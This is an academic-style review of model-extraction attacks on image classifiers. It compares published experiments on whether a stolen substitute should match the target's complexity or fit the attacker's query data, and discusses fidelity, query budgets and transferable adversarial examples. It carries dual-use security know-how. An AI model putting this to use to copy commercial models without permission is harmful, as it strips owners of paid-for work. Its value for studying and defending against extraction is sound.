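# Whether a larger model or harder training data makes a better copy of a deployed classifier

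## How a classifier is copied through its answers

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot see inside it. The most studied case is the image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker sends it pictures and trains a second classifier to give the same labels. The deployed classifier is the target, or "victim" in many papers, and the copy is the substitute, also called the surrogate, thief or knockoff. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models and found that 47 of them covered attacks on image classifiers.

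Owners expose their classifiers because they sell access to them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud company such as Amazon or Google lets customers send inputs to a model, typically charges by the query, and keeps the model's design and parameters secret. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that searching for a good design and good training settings often costs more than the final training run, and that the owner also has to pay for labelled data. The same paper separates two motives for copying: a thief wants to use the service without paying, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to study in order to prepare another attack on the target. These motives call for somewhat different copies,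 as the measures of success below show.

### From queries to a copy

The attacker collects inputs, has the target label them, trains a substitute on the resulting pairs, and tests it. Call the target f, the substitute g and the inputs x₁ to xₙ. When the target returns only a label, the standard training loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(f(xᵢ) | xᵢ)

where p(c | x) is the probability that the substitute gives to class c for input x. Training lowers L by raising the probability of whatever label the target gave. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. If the target calls a cat a dog, then "dog" is the right answer as far as the substitute's training goes.

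A typical run is small. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) let the attacker send the target 5,000 photographs from a public pool of 128,000. They used a tenth of these to tune the training settings and the rest to train the substitute. They then scored the substitute on the target's own test images, which a real attacker would not have.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may ask the target to label an input. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), which studies networks that pass signals as brief pulses, uses a budget of 102,400 queries. One of its attacks starts with 100 labelled images and doubles the set in each of ten rounds by adding altered versions of the images it already has. Repeated queries also count, so an attacker who asks about every image five times to average out inconsistent answers can cover only 20,480 distinct images.

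Another method calculates the target's parameters instead of training a model to imitate it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this from labels alone, but on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, which are far smaller than the classifiers discussed below.

### What the attacker sees

Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of detail in a target's answer: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the probabilities of the few most likely classes, the probabilities of all classes, and the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities. Most of the argument in the field concerns two of these, the top label alone (a "hard label") and the probabilities of all classes.

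Probabilities are more useful for copying a classifier than hard labels, which give only the predicted class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, use the example of a classifier shown a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Such ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the model generalises, and hard labels omit them. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, report that every earlier paper to compare the two kinds of answer got better copies from probabilities. Both they and Raj and Varma still ran their own experiments on hard labels. Raj and Varma explain that many commercial services return nothing else.

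The attacker usually does not know the target's parameters, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the data it was trained on. Some experimenters give the attacker the architecture, or even the training images. This helps estimate the worst case, but it overstates how well the attack would usually work. Real attackers do sometimes know part of the target, because many owners build their classifiers on public models that the attacker can also download.

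### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Let x₁ to x_N now be test images with true labels y₁ to y_N, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Accuracy compares the substitute with the truth, and fidelity (some papers say "agreement") compares it with the target. The two come apart as soon as the target makes mistakes. Take ten test images and two substitutes:

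| Image | True label | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | various | correct | correct | correct |
| 8 | ship | ship | airplane | airplane |
| 9 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| 10 | truck | automobile | truck | automobile |

The target labels eight out of ten images correctly. Copy A labels nine correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, higher than the target's. But it gives the same label as the target on only the first seven, so its fidelity is 70%. Copy B labels seven correctly and matches the target on nine, so its accuracy is 70% and its fidelity is 90%. Someone who wants a free classifier should prefer A, but B is more useful for studying the target's weaknesses because it repeats both of the target's mistakes.

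Fidelity has a practical advantage for the attacker because measuring it requires no true labels. The attacker can hold back some of the queries the target has labelled and check the substitute against them. The measured fidelity depends on the test images, because a copy that agrees with the target on ordinary photographs may disagree with it on unusual ones. It also depends on how accurate the target is.

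Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made to fool the substitute that also fool the target. Adversarial examples are inputs with small alterations, often invisible to a person, that make a model change its answer. There is no standard way to measure transferability. In twelve papers that report it, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues found limits on the size of the alteration ranging from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger alterations transfer more easily. Scores in *Attackers Can Do Better* ranged from 0% to 16%, which Oliynyk and colleagues attribute to a method that makes very slight alterations. Because transferability scores from different papers are hard to compare, most of the comparisons that follow use accuracy and fidelity.

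### Four kinds of attacker's data

The attacker's data are the inputs and the labels the target returned for them. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) sorts the inputs by how they relate to the target's training data.

*Original data* come from the target's training distribution. In the 2023 survey, the term covers only the images used to train the target. In the 2025 review by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, it also covers images from the same dataset that were not used in training.

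*Problem-domain data* show the same kinds of object but come from elsewhere, as when someone attacks a face recogniser with other photographs of faces.

*Unrelated data* (called "non-problem-domain" in the papers) share only the format. For a model that takes photographs, they can be any photographs. The distinction between this kind and the previous one is not always clear, since a broad enough public collection will contain some cats and trucks by chance.

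*Artificial data* are inputs that the attacker generates, ranging from random noise to realistic pictures from an image generator. Attacks that use only artificial data are called "data-free".

The main experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better* covers three of the four kinds of data. Its targets classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The attacker uses CIFAR-10 itself as original data, the CINIC-10 collection as problem-domain data, and pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion as artificial data. Problem-domain data are the least explored kind, appearing in 18% of the 44 earlier papers that the same authors reviewed, compared with 49% for unrelated data. They deserve more study, because photographs of common objects are easy to get and a real attacker would probably start with them.

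### The networks, and what pretraining adds

All the classifiers here are neural networks. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using numbers called parameters, then applies a fixed non-linear step. Training sets the parameters. The number of layers is the network's depth. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image, which greatly reduces the number of parameters.

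| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | convolutional | about 5 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional, with shortcuts | 11.18 |
| ResNet-34 | convolutional, with shortcuts | 21.29 |
| ViT-S/16 | vision transformer | 21.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 85.80 |
| ViT-L/16 | vision transformer | 303.31 |

*Lets keep it simple* (2016) presented SimpleNet as a protest against ever deeper networks and reported that it beat almost all deeper designs with 2 to 25 times fewer parameters. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, which use "shortcuts", connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in. The number in a ResNet's name counts its layers. Among the 47 attack papers in the 2025 review, ResNet-34 is the most common target and ResNet-18 the most common substitute. *An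 Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It does very well after training on large amounts of data.

A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns only from the task at hand. A pretrained network has already learned from a large general dataset. The ResNets in Raj and Varma's experiments were pretrained on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a public photograph collection, and the ViTs on 14 million from a larger version of it. Full fine-tuning adapts a pretrained network to a new task by adjusting every layer. Linear probing freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal description of the image into a label. Linear probing takes little compute and works well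 when the frozen layers already describe images in a way that separates the new classes.

An attacker can download pretrained networks as easily as an owner can, so both sides can use pretraining. It also makes the literature harder to interpret, because in 29 of the 47 papers in the 2025 review, the authors do not state whether the substitute started from scratch or from pretrained parameters.

### Four meanings of "complexity"

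Advice about how complex a substitute should be is hard to assess, because the word covers at least four things.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of model complexity to look up and perhaps the least informative. ResNet-34 and ViT-S/16 have nearly the same number of parameters but little else in common. In *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) consider the count a weak measure for deep networks, which often have more parameters than they need.

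A network with more *depth*, meaning more layers, isn't necessarily larger and doesn't necessarily need more computation. The 34-layer network built by Kaiming He and colleagues needs 3.6 billion multiply-add operations per image, while VGG-19, an older network with 19 layers, needs 19.6 billion.

*Capacity* is the range of functions a model can learn in practice. Hu and colleagues separate the most complicated function a design could express from the complexity of the function it holds after training. Their example is f(x) = ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic, but with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is the straight line x + 1. Deep networks may also end up much simpler than their design allows. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 34-layer network without shortcuts made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). The larger network could in principle have copied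 the smaller one and passed the signal unchanged through the extra layers, but training did not find that solution. Adding shortcuts raised the 34-layer network's usable capacity without changing its depth or parameter count. Its error fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network hardly changed.

*Difficulty* is a property of the problem, not the network. A task can be hard to learn (telling apart 67 kinds of indoor scene is harder than telling ships from frogs), and so can a particular set of labelled images for that task. Researchers usually judge a set's difficulty by how well models score on it. Hu and colleagues note that the same network, trained in the same way, learns a much simpler function from data that a straight line can separate than from ImageNet. A large substitute trained on easy data may therefore leave most of its capacity unused.

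### The attacker's choice

Extraction resembles knowledge distillation, the technique Hinton and colleagues introduced for training a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher". Someone distilling a model normally owns the teacher, has its probabilities and training data, and wants a smaller model. But an attacker may have only hard labels and substitute images, and has no particular reason to want a small copy.

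An attacker with a limited number of queries must decide whether to put effort into a larger or more complex substitute or into harder data. Published advice falls into three camps. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues concluded from five earlier papers that the substitute must be at least as complex as the target. Two years later, *Attackers Can Do Better*, by the same three authors, argued that the attacker should gather harder data and choose an architecture to fit that data, not the target's complexity. Raj and Varma recommend fine-tuning a strong public pretrained model, whatever the target is.

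These positions are hard to test against one another. ViT-L/16 is both the largest network in the table above and among the most heavily pretrained, so when it makes the best copy, the result supports both the first position and the third. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, SimpleNet is both the smallest substitute and the only one trained from scratch, so a poor score could come from its size or its lack of pretraining.

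## The case for a substitute at least as complex as the target

The advice to make the substitute at least as complex as the target rests on a short argument:

1. A model with too little capacity cannot represent the target's function, however many queries the attacker sends.
2. The target's size indicates how much capacity its function needs.
3. So the substitute should be at least as large as the target.

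The claim about too little capacity is hard to deny, but the claim about the target's size is empirical and open to doubt, because owners often deploy networks with more parameters than the task requires. The conclusion also sets a minimum size for the substitute but no maximum, which tacitly assumes that extra capacity doesn't harm the copy.

### What VC dimension proves

In *PRADA*, a paper mainly about detecting extraction attacks, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) support the claim about capacity with a result from statistical learning theory. They write that a classifier of low VC dimension cannot perfectly reproduce one of high complexity. VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how many labellings a class of models can fit. For two-label classifiers, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

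Straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight possible ways, but they cannot do the same for any set of four. For example, if two opposite corners of a square have one label and the other two corners have another, no straight line separates the labels. Lines therefore have VC dimension 3. Quadratic curves, which can split that square, have VC dimension 6.

Suppose the target comes from the quadratic class and the attacker can use only lines. Some quadratic curve labels a set of six points in a way that no line can. If the target is that curve, no line can copy it perfectly.

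This result doesn't fully support the advice, because it shows only that a substitute from the smaller class can't copy some targets in the larger one, and the deployed classifier may not be among them. A quadratic curve whose second-order terms are zero, for example, is a straight line, so a line can copy it perfectly. The result also rules out only a perfect copy. On the square, the best line agrees with the target at three corners, and if 2% of the test inputs lie near the fourth, the copy's fidelity is 98%. A larger class may also contain a perfect copy that training never finds, as the experiments by He and colleagues showed with the 34-layer network without shortcuts.

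The same theory gives a reason to avoid excess capacity. Under the standard bound, a model trained on n labelled examples from a class of VC dimension d will, with high probability, make more errors on new inputs than on its training set by at most an amount of the order

√(d · log(n/d) / n)

For an attacker, an "error" is a disagreement with the target, and the query budget limits n. Raising d while n stays fixed loosens the bound. Modern networks can have far more parameters than the attacker has images, and for them the bound is usually too loose to predict anything. The theory therefore supports a minimum in principle, but it doesn't show where that minimum is or whether a very large substitute makes a worse copy.

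### Five targets crossed with five substitutes

Juuti and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They trained five networks, with one to five layers, on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. They attacked each network with substitutes of all five designs, ten times per pairing. All the networks started from random parameters. Each attack began with a small set of real digits, which the attacker doubled in each of seven rounds by adding altered versions of the pictures already in the set.

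The agreement results fit the advice. Substitutes with fewer layers than the target agreed with it much less often than a matching substitute did, and in some pairings agreement was lower at the end of the attack than at the start. Matching or exceeding the target's depth was, in the paper's words, "almost always beneficial".

The results for transferability were different. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target when the substitute had the same design, and the relative change in that share for each mismatched substitute.

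| Target | Parameters | Matched | 1-layer copy | 2-layer copy | 3-layer copy | 4-layer copy | 5-layer copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 7,851 | 99.4% | – | −0.7% | −34.8% | −46.7% | −38.4% |
| 2 layers | 159,011 | 64.6% | −70.0% | – | −73.5% | −75.5% | −61.0% |
| 3 layers | 1,090,171 | 78.4% | −85.2% | −84.9% | – | −49.4% | −52.9% |
| 4 layers | 486,011 | 36.3% | −72.2% | −58.1% | −24.8% | – | −0.3% |
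| 5 layers | 488,571 | 15.5% | −67.7% | −67.1% | −29.7% | +8.4% | – |

Of the 20 mismatches, 19 lowered transferability, though two of those drops were under 1%. The exception was a four-layer copy of the five-layer target, which raised the score from 15.5% to about 16.8%. Every substitute deeper than its target did worse than the matched one, and the three deeper than the two-layer target lost between 61% and 76% of the matched score. An attacker who wants adversarial examples would conclude from this table that the substitute should resemble the target, rather than just be at least as complex.

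It is also unclear what kind of complexity the experiment varied. Juuti and colleagues order their networks by number of layers, but the three-layer network has 1,090,171 parameters and the five-layer one has 488,571. (Most of the three-layer network's parameters are in a fully connected layer, whose input is larger because only one pooling step has shrunk the picture.) The paper reports lower agreement for shallower substitutes as a group, which includes three-layer copies of the four- and five-layer targets. Those copies had more than twice as many parameters as their targets, so they should have done well if parameter count were what mattered. The experiment therefore supports matching the target's depth and, if anything, counts against matching its size.

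Even the case for depth doesn't separate depth from network type, because the step from two layers to three also adds convolutional layers. The table suggests that type matters a good deal, because the four- and five-layer networks, which are similar in design and nearly equal in size, can substitute for each other with hardly any loss.

The agreement results also don't isolate the effect of capacity, because changing the substitute changed the training data too. The attacker made each altered picture by nudging an existing one in the direction that most increased the current substitute's error, so different substitutes produced different queries. A shallow copy may have agreed less with its target because it could not represent the target's function, or because it generated less useful training data.

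### When the larger copy does worse

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a similar comparison with harder tasks and larger networks. The low-, base- and high-complexity designs have two, three and four blocks of convolutional layers. The targets classify MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The attacker sends photographs from ImageNet and gets hard labels back. The scores for the matched base networks match those the paper gives for copies trained on its full pool of 100,000 photographs, so every substitute seems to have learned from the same pictures. That would remove the problem with the queries in the MNIST experiment.

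The table gives the agreement between target and substitute on the target's own test set, in percent.

| Task | Target | Low-complexity copy | Base copy | High-complexity copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | low | 98.73 | 98.15 | 97.63 |
| | base | 97.21 | 98.81 | 98.10 |
| | high | 96.75 | 98.05 | 98.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | low | 87.15 | 80.15 | 75.26 |
| | base | 81.50 | 84.17 | 79.88 |
| | high | 79.83 | 73.35 | 84.01 |
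| CIFAR-10 | low | 78.34 | 76.83 | 74.48 |
| | base | 80.66 | 81.57 | 81.80 |
| | high | 74.34 | 79.17 | 78.82 |
| GTSRB | low | 95.02 | 92.30 | 86.88 |
| | base | 90.08 | 91.42 | 91.28 |
| | high | 80.95 | 86.50 | 84.69 |

The matched substitute is best in nine of the twelve rows, and in two of the other three the best substitute is simpler than the target. Substitutes more complex than the target did worse than matched ones in 11 of 12 pairings, by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all twelve. Simpler substitutes did worse than matched ones in 10 of 12, by an average of 2.4 points. In these figures, exceeding the target's complexity hurts at least as much as falling short of it, so they support only the first half of the advice to "match or exceed" it.

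Pal and colleagues explain the pattern by underfitting and overfitting. A substitute that is too simple cannot fit labels from a more complicated function, while one that is too complex fits accidental features of the labelled photographs and then generalises poorly to the test images. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, an underfitting copy should disagree with the target even on the photographs it trained on, while an overfitting copy should disagree mainly on new ones. The comparison covers only agreement on test images, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Each pairing also has only one score, and some of the scores look erratic. For the high-complexity Fashion-MNIST target, the low-complexity copy beats the base one by more than six points, which would not be expected from either underfitting or overfitting.

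Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, found more cases in which the larger copy did worse. They studied attackers who have no suitable pretrained model, and they measured accuracy, not fidelity. In one experiment the target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With 100,000 queries, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 23.6% accuracy, while a ResNet-50, the same design as the target, reached 18.1%. With a million queries the ResNet-50 reached 77.8%. Its poor result at 100,000 queries was therefore clearly due to a shortage of data, not to any limit on what it could represent. They did not report a ResNet-18 result for a million queries, so it is unknown whether the order would have reversed.

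The other experiment used Fashion-MNIST and three network designs: a two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters, the convolutional network LeNet with about 400,000, and a resized AlexNet with about 4 million. The attacker queried the target with white noise. When the target was the two-layer network, the substitute's accuracy fell as its size grew, from 40.9% for a two-layer copy to 28.1% for LeNet and 24.1% for AlexNet. When the target was LeNet, a LeNet copy reached 62.6% and an AlexNet copy 25.1%.

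Zhang and colleagues conclude that more complexity does not always help and that matching the target's structure is not always best either. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. For each of the three targets, the matched substitute performed best. Matching looks worse only when the substitute is fixed and the target varies, which is of little use to an attacker, who chooses the substitute and not the target. In that comparison, an AlexNet substitute scored 25.1% against LeNet and 23.7% against another AlexNet.

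Pal and colleagues found that white-noise queries make a target return a few labels over and over, mostly "6" from their MNIST classifier and mostly "frog" from the CIFAR-10 one. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, argue that the critical factor in attacks with generated data is keeping the samples diverse across all the classes. Noise queries produce nearly the opposite, a one-sided training set that a large substitute can easily overfit. So the noise experiment shows that excess capacity can hurt when the data are poor, but it doesn't show what would happen with good data.

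### When the match hardly matters

Other experiments found almost no penalty for using a large substitute. In *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked which facts about a target are most useful to an attacker. A side-channel attack works out such facts from physical traces, such as how a program uses a processor's memory cache while the model runs on the same device. This takes effort, so it makes sense to ask whether the target's architecture is worth learning.

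One comparison used WideResNets, networks with shortcut connections whose layers can be widened without adding depth, on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, with a limit of 20,000 queries. All the networks had 28 layers. Their layers were one, five or ten times the basic width, and the networks occupied about 1.4, 35 and 139 megabytes respectively. When the target was the narrowest network, the three substitutes, from narrowest to widest, reached 43%, 56% and 57% of its accuracy. When the target was the widest, they reached 26%, 37% and 39%.

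Here the widest substitute was best for all three targets. For the narrowest target, a copy about a hundred times larger than the target beat a copy of the same size by 14 points. This supports the assumption that extra capacity does no harm, but it goes against the claim that the target's size indicates how much capacity the copy needs. If that claim were right, the best substitute, or at least the point where more width stopped helping, should have changed with the target, but it did not. For each target, most of the gain came between the narrowest and the middle substitute.

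One possible reason extra capacity helped here but hurt in the experiments by Pal and colleagues is that they added it by stacking more convolutional blocks, while Lee and colleagues widened networks that had shortcuts. Extra depth without shortcuts can make a network harder to train, so the "high-complexity" copies may have had less usable capacity than the name suggests. This would not explain why the ResNet-50 did worse than a ResNet-18, since both have shortcuts, but the shortage of queries is enough to explain that result.

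A second comparison by Lee and colleagues tested four substitutes against two VGG targets, of 16 and 19 layers, on two photograph classification tasks. Against VGG-16, all four substitutes reached between 86% and 88% of the target's accuracy on indoor scenes and between 92% and 94% on a set of 256 object classes. The largest gap came from copying VGG-19 with the slightly shallower VGG-16, which reached 83% of the target's accuracy on indoor scenes, while a VGG-19 substitute reached 90%. A ResNet-101 also reached 90%. Lee and colleagues count it as a high-complexity substitute, which fits its depth but not its parameter count, since it takes up 164 megabytes and VGG-19 takes up 536. They conclude that the choice of architecture becomes insignificant once the substitute is complex enough.

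Input resolution, the size in pixels of the images a network accepts, made far more difference. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 targets and substitutes at four resolutions, from 32 to 224 pixels a side. Matching the target's resolution gave the best copy in 44 of 48 cases. The substitute's relative accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points when its resolution was lower than the target's, and by 24 points when it was higher. In some cases, 30,000 queries at the target's resolution produced a better copy than 90,000 at a different one.

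A service resizes incoming pictures to suit its own network. If the attacker sends a picture of 224 pixels a side and the target shrinks it to 32, the target labels a blurred version that may look like something else. The substitute then trains on the sharp original with that label. This mismatch is unrelated to capacity, because a ResNet-50 has practically the same number of parameters at every resolution. Lee and colleagues conclude that hiding the input resolution is more useful to owners than hiding the architecture.

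Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, also varied the substitute's design, but in an unusual setting where several participants train one network together. Each participant holds the first layers and a central server holds the rest, so a dishonest participant who wants the whole network has to reconstruct only the server's part. The server returns only gradients, the numbers used to adjust a network's parameters during training, and no predictions.

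Li and colleagues tested five attacks on an 11-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10 with five layers on the server. They ran each attack with a matching copy of the server's part and with four variants: one layer longer, one layer shorter, twice as wide and half as wide. In the two strongest attacks, which use some of the real training data, fidelity stayed between 93.9% and 94.8% for every design. The half-width copy had the lowest fidelity in four of the five attacks, which is mild evidence for a minimum capacity. In the attack that uses generated images, its fidelity was 67.6%, compared with 82.7% for the matching design.

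The fifth attack trains the copy to reproduce the server's gradients, and it worked only when the two architectures matched. Fidelity was 69.6% in that case and between 11% and 19% with the variants, including the longer and wider ones. This looks like the transferability result in *PRADA*. Adversarial examples and gradient matching both depend on how a network responds to small changes in its input, and two networks can give the same labels while responding differently. If that is the right explanation, resemblance to the target matters most to attackers who need more than its labels. Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence about copying a whole classifier, because their attacker starts with more than half of the layers.

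### Where the view stands now

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still describe the view as common practice, writing that attackers typically choose architectures with at least as much capacity as the suspected target, and that matching the architecture becomes critical for complex models. They offer no new experiment on the point. Their description also does not fit well with the 2025 review of attack papers, in which the most common substitute (ResNet-18) was about half the size of the most common target (ResNet-34), although the review counted targets and substitutes separately, so the two did not always appear together. Oliynyk and colleagues endorsed the rule in 2023, but by 2025 they had turned to fitting the substitute to the data.

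*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, November 2025) is even harder to reconcile with the rule. The researchers copied a network with 128 million parameters that works on graphs, which are collections of linked items such as research papers joined by citations. The network turns each item and its neighbourhood into an embedding, a list of numbers, and classifies the item by finding the label whose description has the most similar embedding. The attacker sees the embeddings, which reveal much more than a label would, and can download the part of the system that handles the descriptions.

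The three substitutes had 11.1 million, 2.9 million and 0.95 million parameters, and their fidelity averaged about 86%, 83% and 80% over seven test collections. The smallest had less than a hundredth of the target's parameters but still gave the same label as the target about four times out of five, so the target's size was a poor guide to the capacity a useful copy needs. Fidelity rose with size, but the largest substitute was also the only one with the target's type of architecture, so either size or architecture could be the cause. Xu and colleagues did not train a substitute as large as the target, and one might have closed some of the remaining gap.

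The largest copy was, however, the least accurate, averaging 58.1%, compared with about 62% for each of the two smaller copies and 62.4% for the target. A thief who wanted a free classifier would have done better with either of the smaller copies, while an attacker doing reconnaissance would have done better with the largest.

Xu and colleagues also cut the number of queries. With 500 queries drawn from a mixture of three collections of academic papers, the largest and middle substitutes both averaged 64% accuracy on academic test collections, and the smallest averaged 62%. With 100 queries from the same mixture, the largest dropped to 44.4%, the middle one to 57.7% and the smallest to 47.7%. The target was the same 128-million-parameter network throughout, so its size cannot explain why the ranking changed. The shortage of data is a likelier cause, although they also trained the substitutes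 for longer when using 100 queries (200 passes through the data instead of 60).

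## The case for fitting the substitute to the data

The graph experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the best substitute depends partly on how much data the attacker has. Oliynyk and colleagues had already proposed a similar rule in *Attackers Can Do Better*, presented at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning in April 2025. Under their rule, the substitute's complexity should fit the attacker's data, however complex the target is.

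### Why the target's size may mislead

A classifier's owner may deploy a network with much more capacity than the task requires, and an attacker has no reason to repeat that choice if a simpler network would do. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ResNet-34 that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch has 21 million parameters and reaches 93.61% accuracy. *Lets keep it simple* reports about 92% for slimmed-down SimpleNets with only 310,000 to 460,000 parameters.

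In the training loss given earlier, the target f appears only through its labels f(xᵢ), so its size can affect training only by changing those labels. If a small target and a large one label the attacker's images identically, they produce the same training set, and the attacker has no reason to choose a different substitute for each.

Oliynyk and colleagues therefore base the choice on the labelled data, expecting a more complex architecture to help when the images are harder to learn or when there are more of them. The VC bound in the previous section, which does not involve the target, is consistent with their expectation about quantity, since more labelled images allow a more complex substitute for the same penalty.

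Their explanation is that a substitute with more samples has more information to process. If a larger network does better with 45,000 queries, it is probably because it generalises better from them. The smaller network can't be running out of capacity to store the labels. A hard label for one of ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 45,000 labels carry at most about 150,000 bits, and ResNet-18 has about 75 parameters for each bit.

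The same shift away from the target appears in how they measure the effort of an attack. Their 2023 survey divided the number of queries by the number of parameters in the target. 45,000 queries then come to about 0.009 per parameter for SimpleNet and 0.002 for ResNet-34, as if stealing the larger network took a quarter of the effort. The 2025 paper divides by the number of images the target was trained on, which gives 0.9 queries per image for both networks.

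### Three targets, three substitutes and three kinds of data

All three targets classify CIFAR-10. One is a SimpleNet trained from scratch, with 91.76% accuracy. The other two are ResNet-34s, one trained from scratch (93.61%) and one pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%). The substitutes are a SimpleNet with random initial parameters, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 that are both pretrained on ImageNet.

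The attacker sees only hard labels and has 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000 queries. The images come from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 or an image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues judge CINIC-10 harder than CIFAR-10 and the generated images easier.

The reported figure of 180 substitutes is the number per target, one for each combination of three architectures, three kinds of data, five budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The total is 540, though slightly fewer of these attacks are distinct, because one of the four methods only selects images from a pool of 45,000 and so makes no difference when the attacker uses the whole pool. The comparison of architectures uses the attacks with randomly chosen images, 45 per target.

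The budgets leave out another 5,000 images that the attacker uses to choose the training settings. The target has to label these images too before the attacker can measure fidelity on them, so an attack with a nominal budget of 1,000 uses 6,000 labels. In their later review of attack papers, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting such labels in the budget.

CINIC-10 also overlaps with the other data in the experiment. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built it from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 210,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures, as described in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*. Two ninths of a random sample would therefore be original data, and the rest would come from the collection used to pretrain both ResNets. *Attackers Can Do Better* does not mention removing the CIFAR-10 images. The overlap doesn't obviously favour either ResNet, but it makes CINIC-10 a less clean test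 of the effect of different, harder data.

### ResNet-18 against ResNet-34

SimpleNet also lacks the ResNets' pretraining, so comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34 comes closest to isolating the effect of size. These two share a design and were pretrained on the same data, but ResNet-34 has more layers and about twice as many parameters. The table gives ResNet-34's fidelity minus ResNet-18's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the larger copy agreed with the target more often.

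| Attacker's data | Target | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet | −1.30 | −1.11 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| | ResNet-34, from scratch | −3.76 | −1.30 | −0.50 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | ResNet-34, pretrained | −0.89 | +1.97 | +0.42 | +1.03 | +1.40 |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | −2.21 | −1.84 | −0.58 | +1.16 | +0.66 |
| | ResNet-34, from scratch | +1.69 | −0.63 | +0.77 | +1.27 | +0.62 |
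| | ResNet-34, pretrained | +1.58 | +2.54 | +2.91 | +2.18 | +1.49 |
| Generated | SimpleNet | −1.49 | −1.53 | +1.60 | +1.75 | +2.10 |
| | ResNet-34, from scratch | −0.88 | −0.36 | +1.46 | −0.38 | +0.16 |
| | ResNet-34, pretrained | −0.62 | −5.05 | −0.81 | +2.68 | +2.38 |

ResNet-34 wins 7 of the 15 comparisons on CIFAR-10, 11 of 15 on CINIC-10 and 7 of 15 on the generated pictures. The pattern by query budget is more regular, with ResNet-34 winning two of nine comparisons at 1,000 queries, two at 5,000, five at 10,000, seven at 20,000 and all nine at 45,000.

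The results for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and attacked with original data count directly against the older rule. Using the target's own architecture gave the attacker a worse copy at the smaller query budgets and almost no advantage at the largest. With 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy reached 82.50% fidelity and the ResNet-34 copy only 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 93.40% and 93.50%.

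The winners at each budget fit the claim that more data justify a larger network. Zhang and colleagues also report a result consistent with this claim, in which a ResNet-18 copy of an ImageNet classifier beat a ResNet-50 copy at 100,000 queries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the attacker had about 100 images per class, the same as an attacker with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10.

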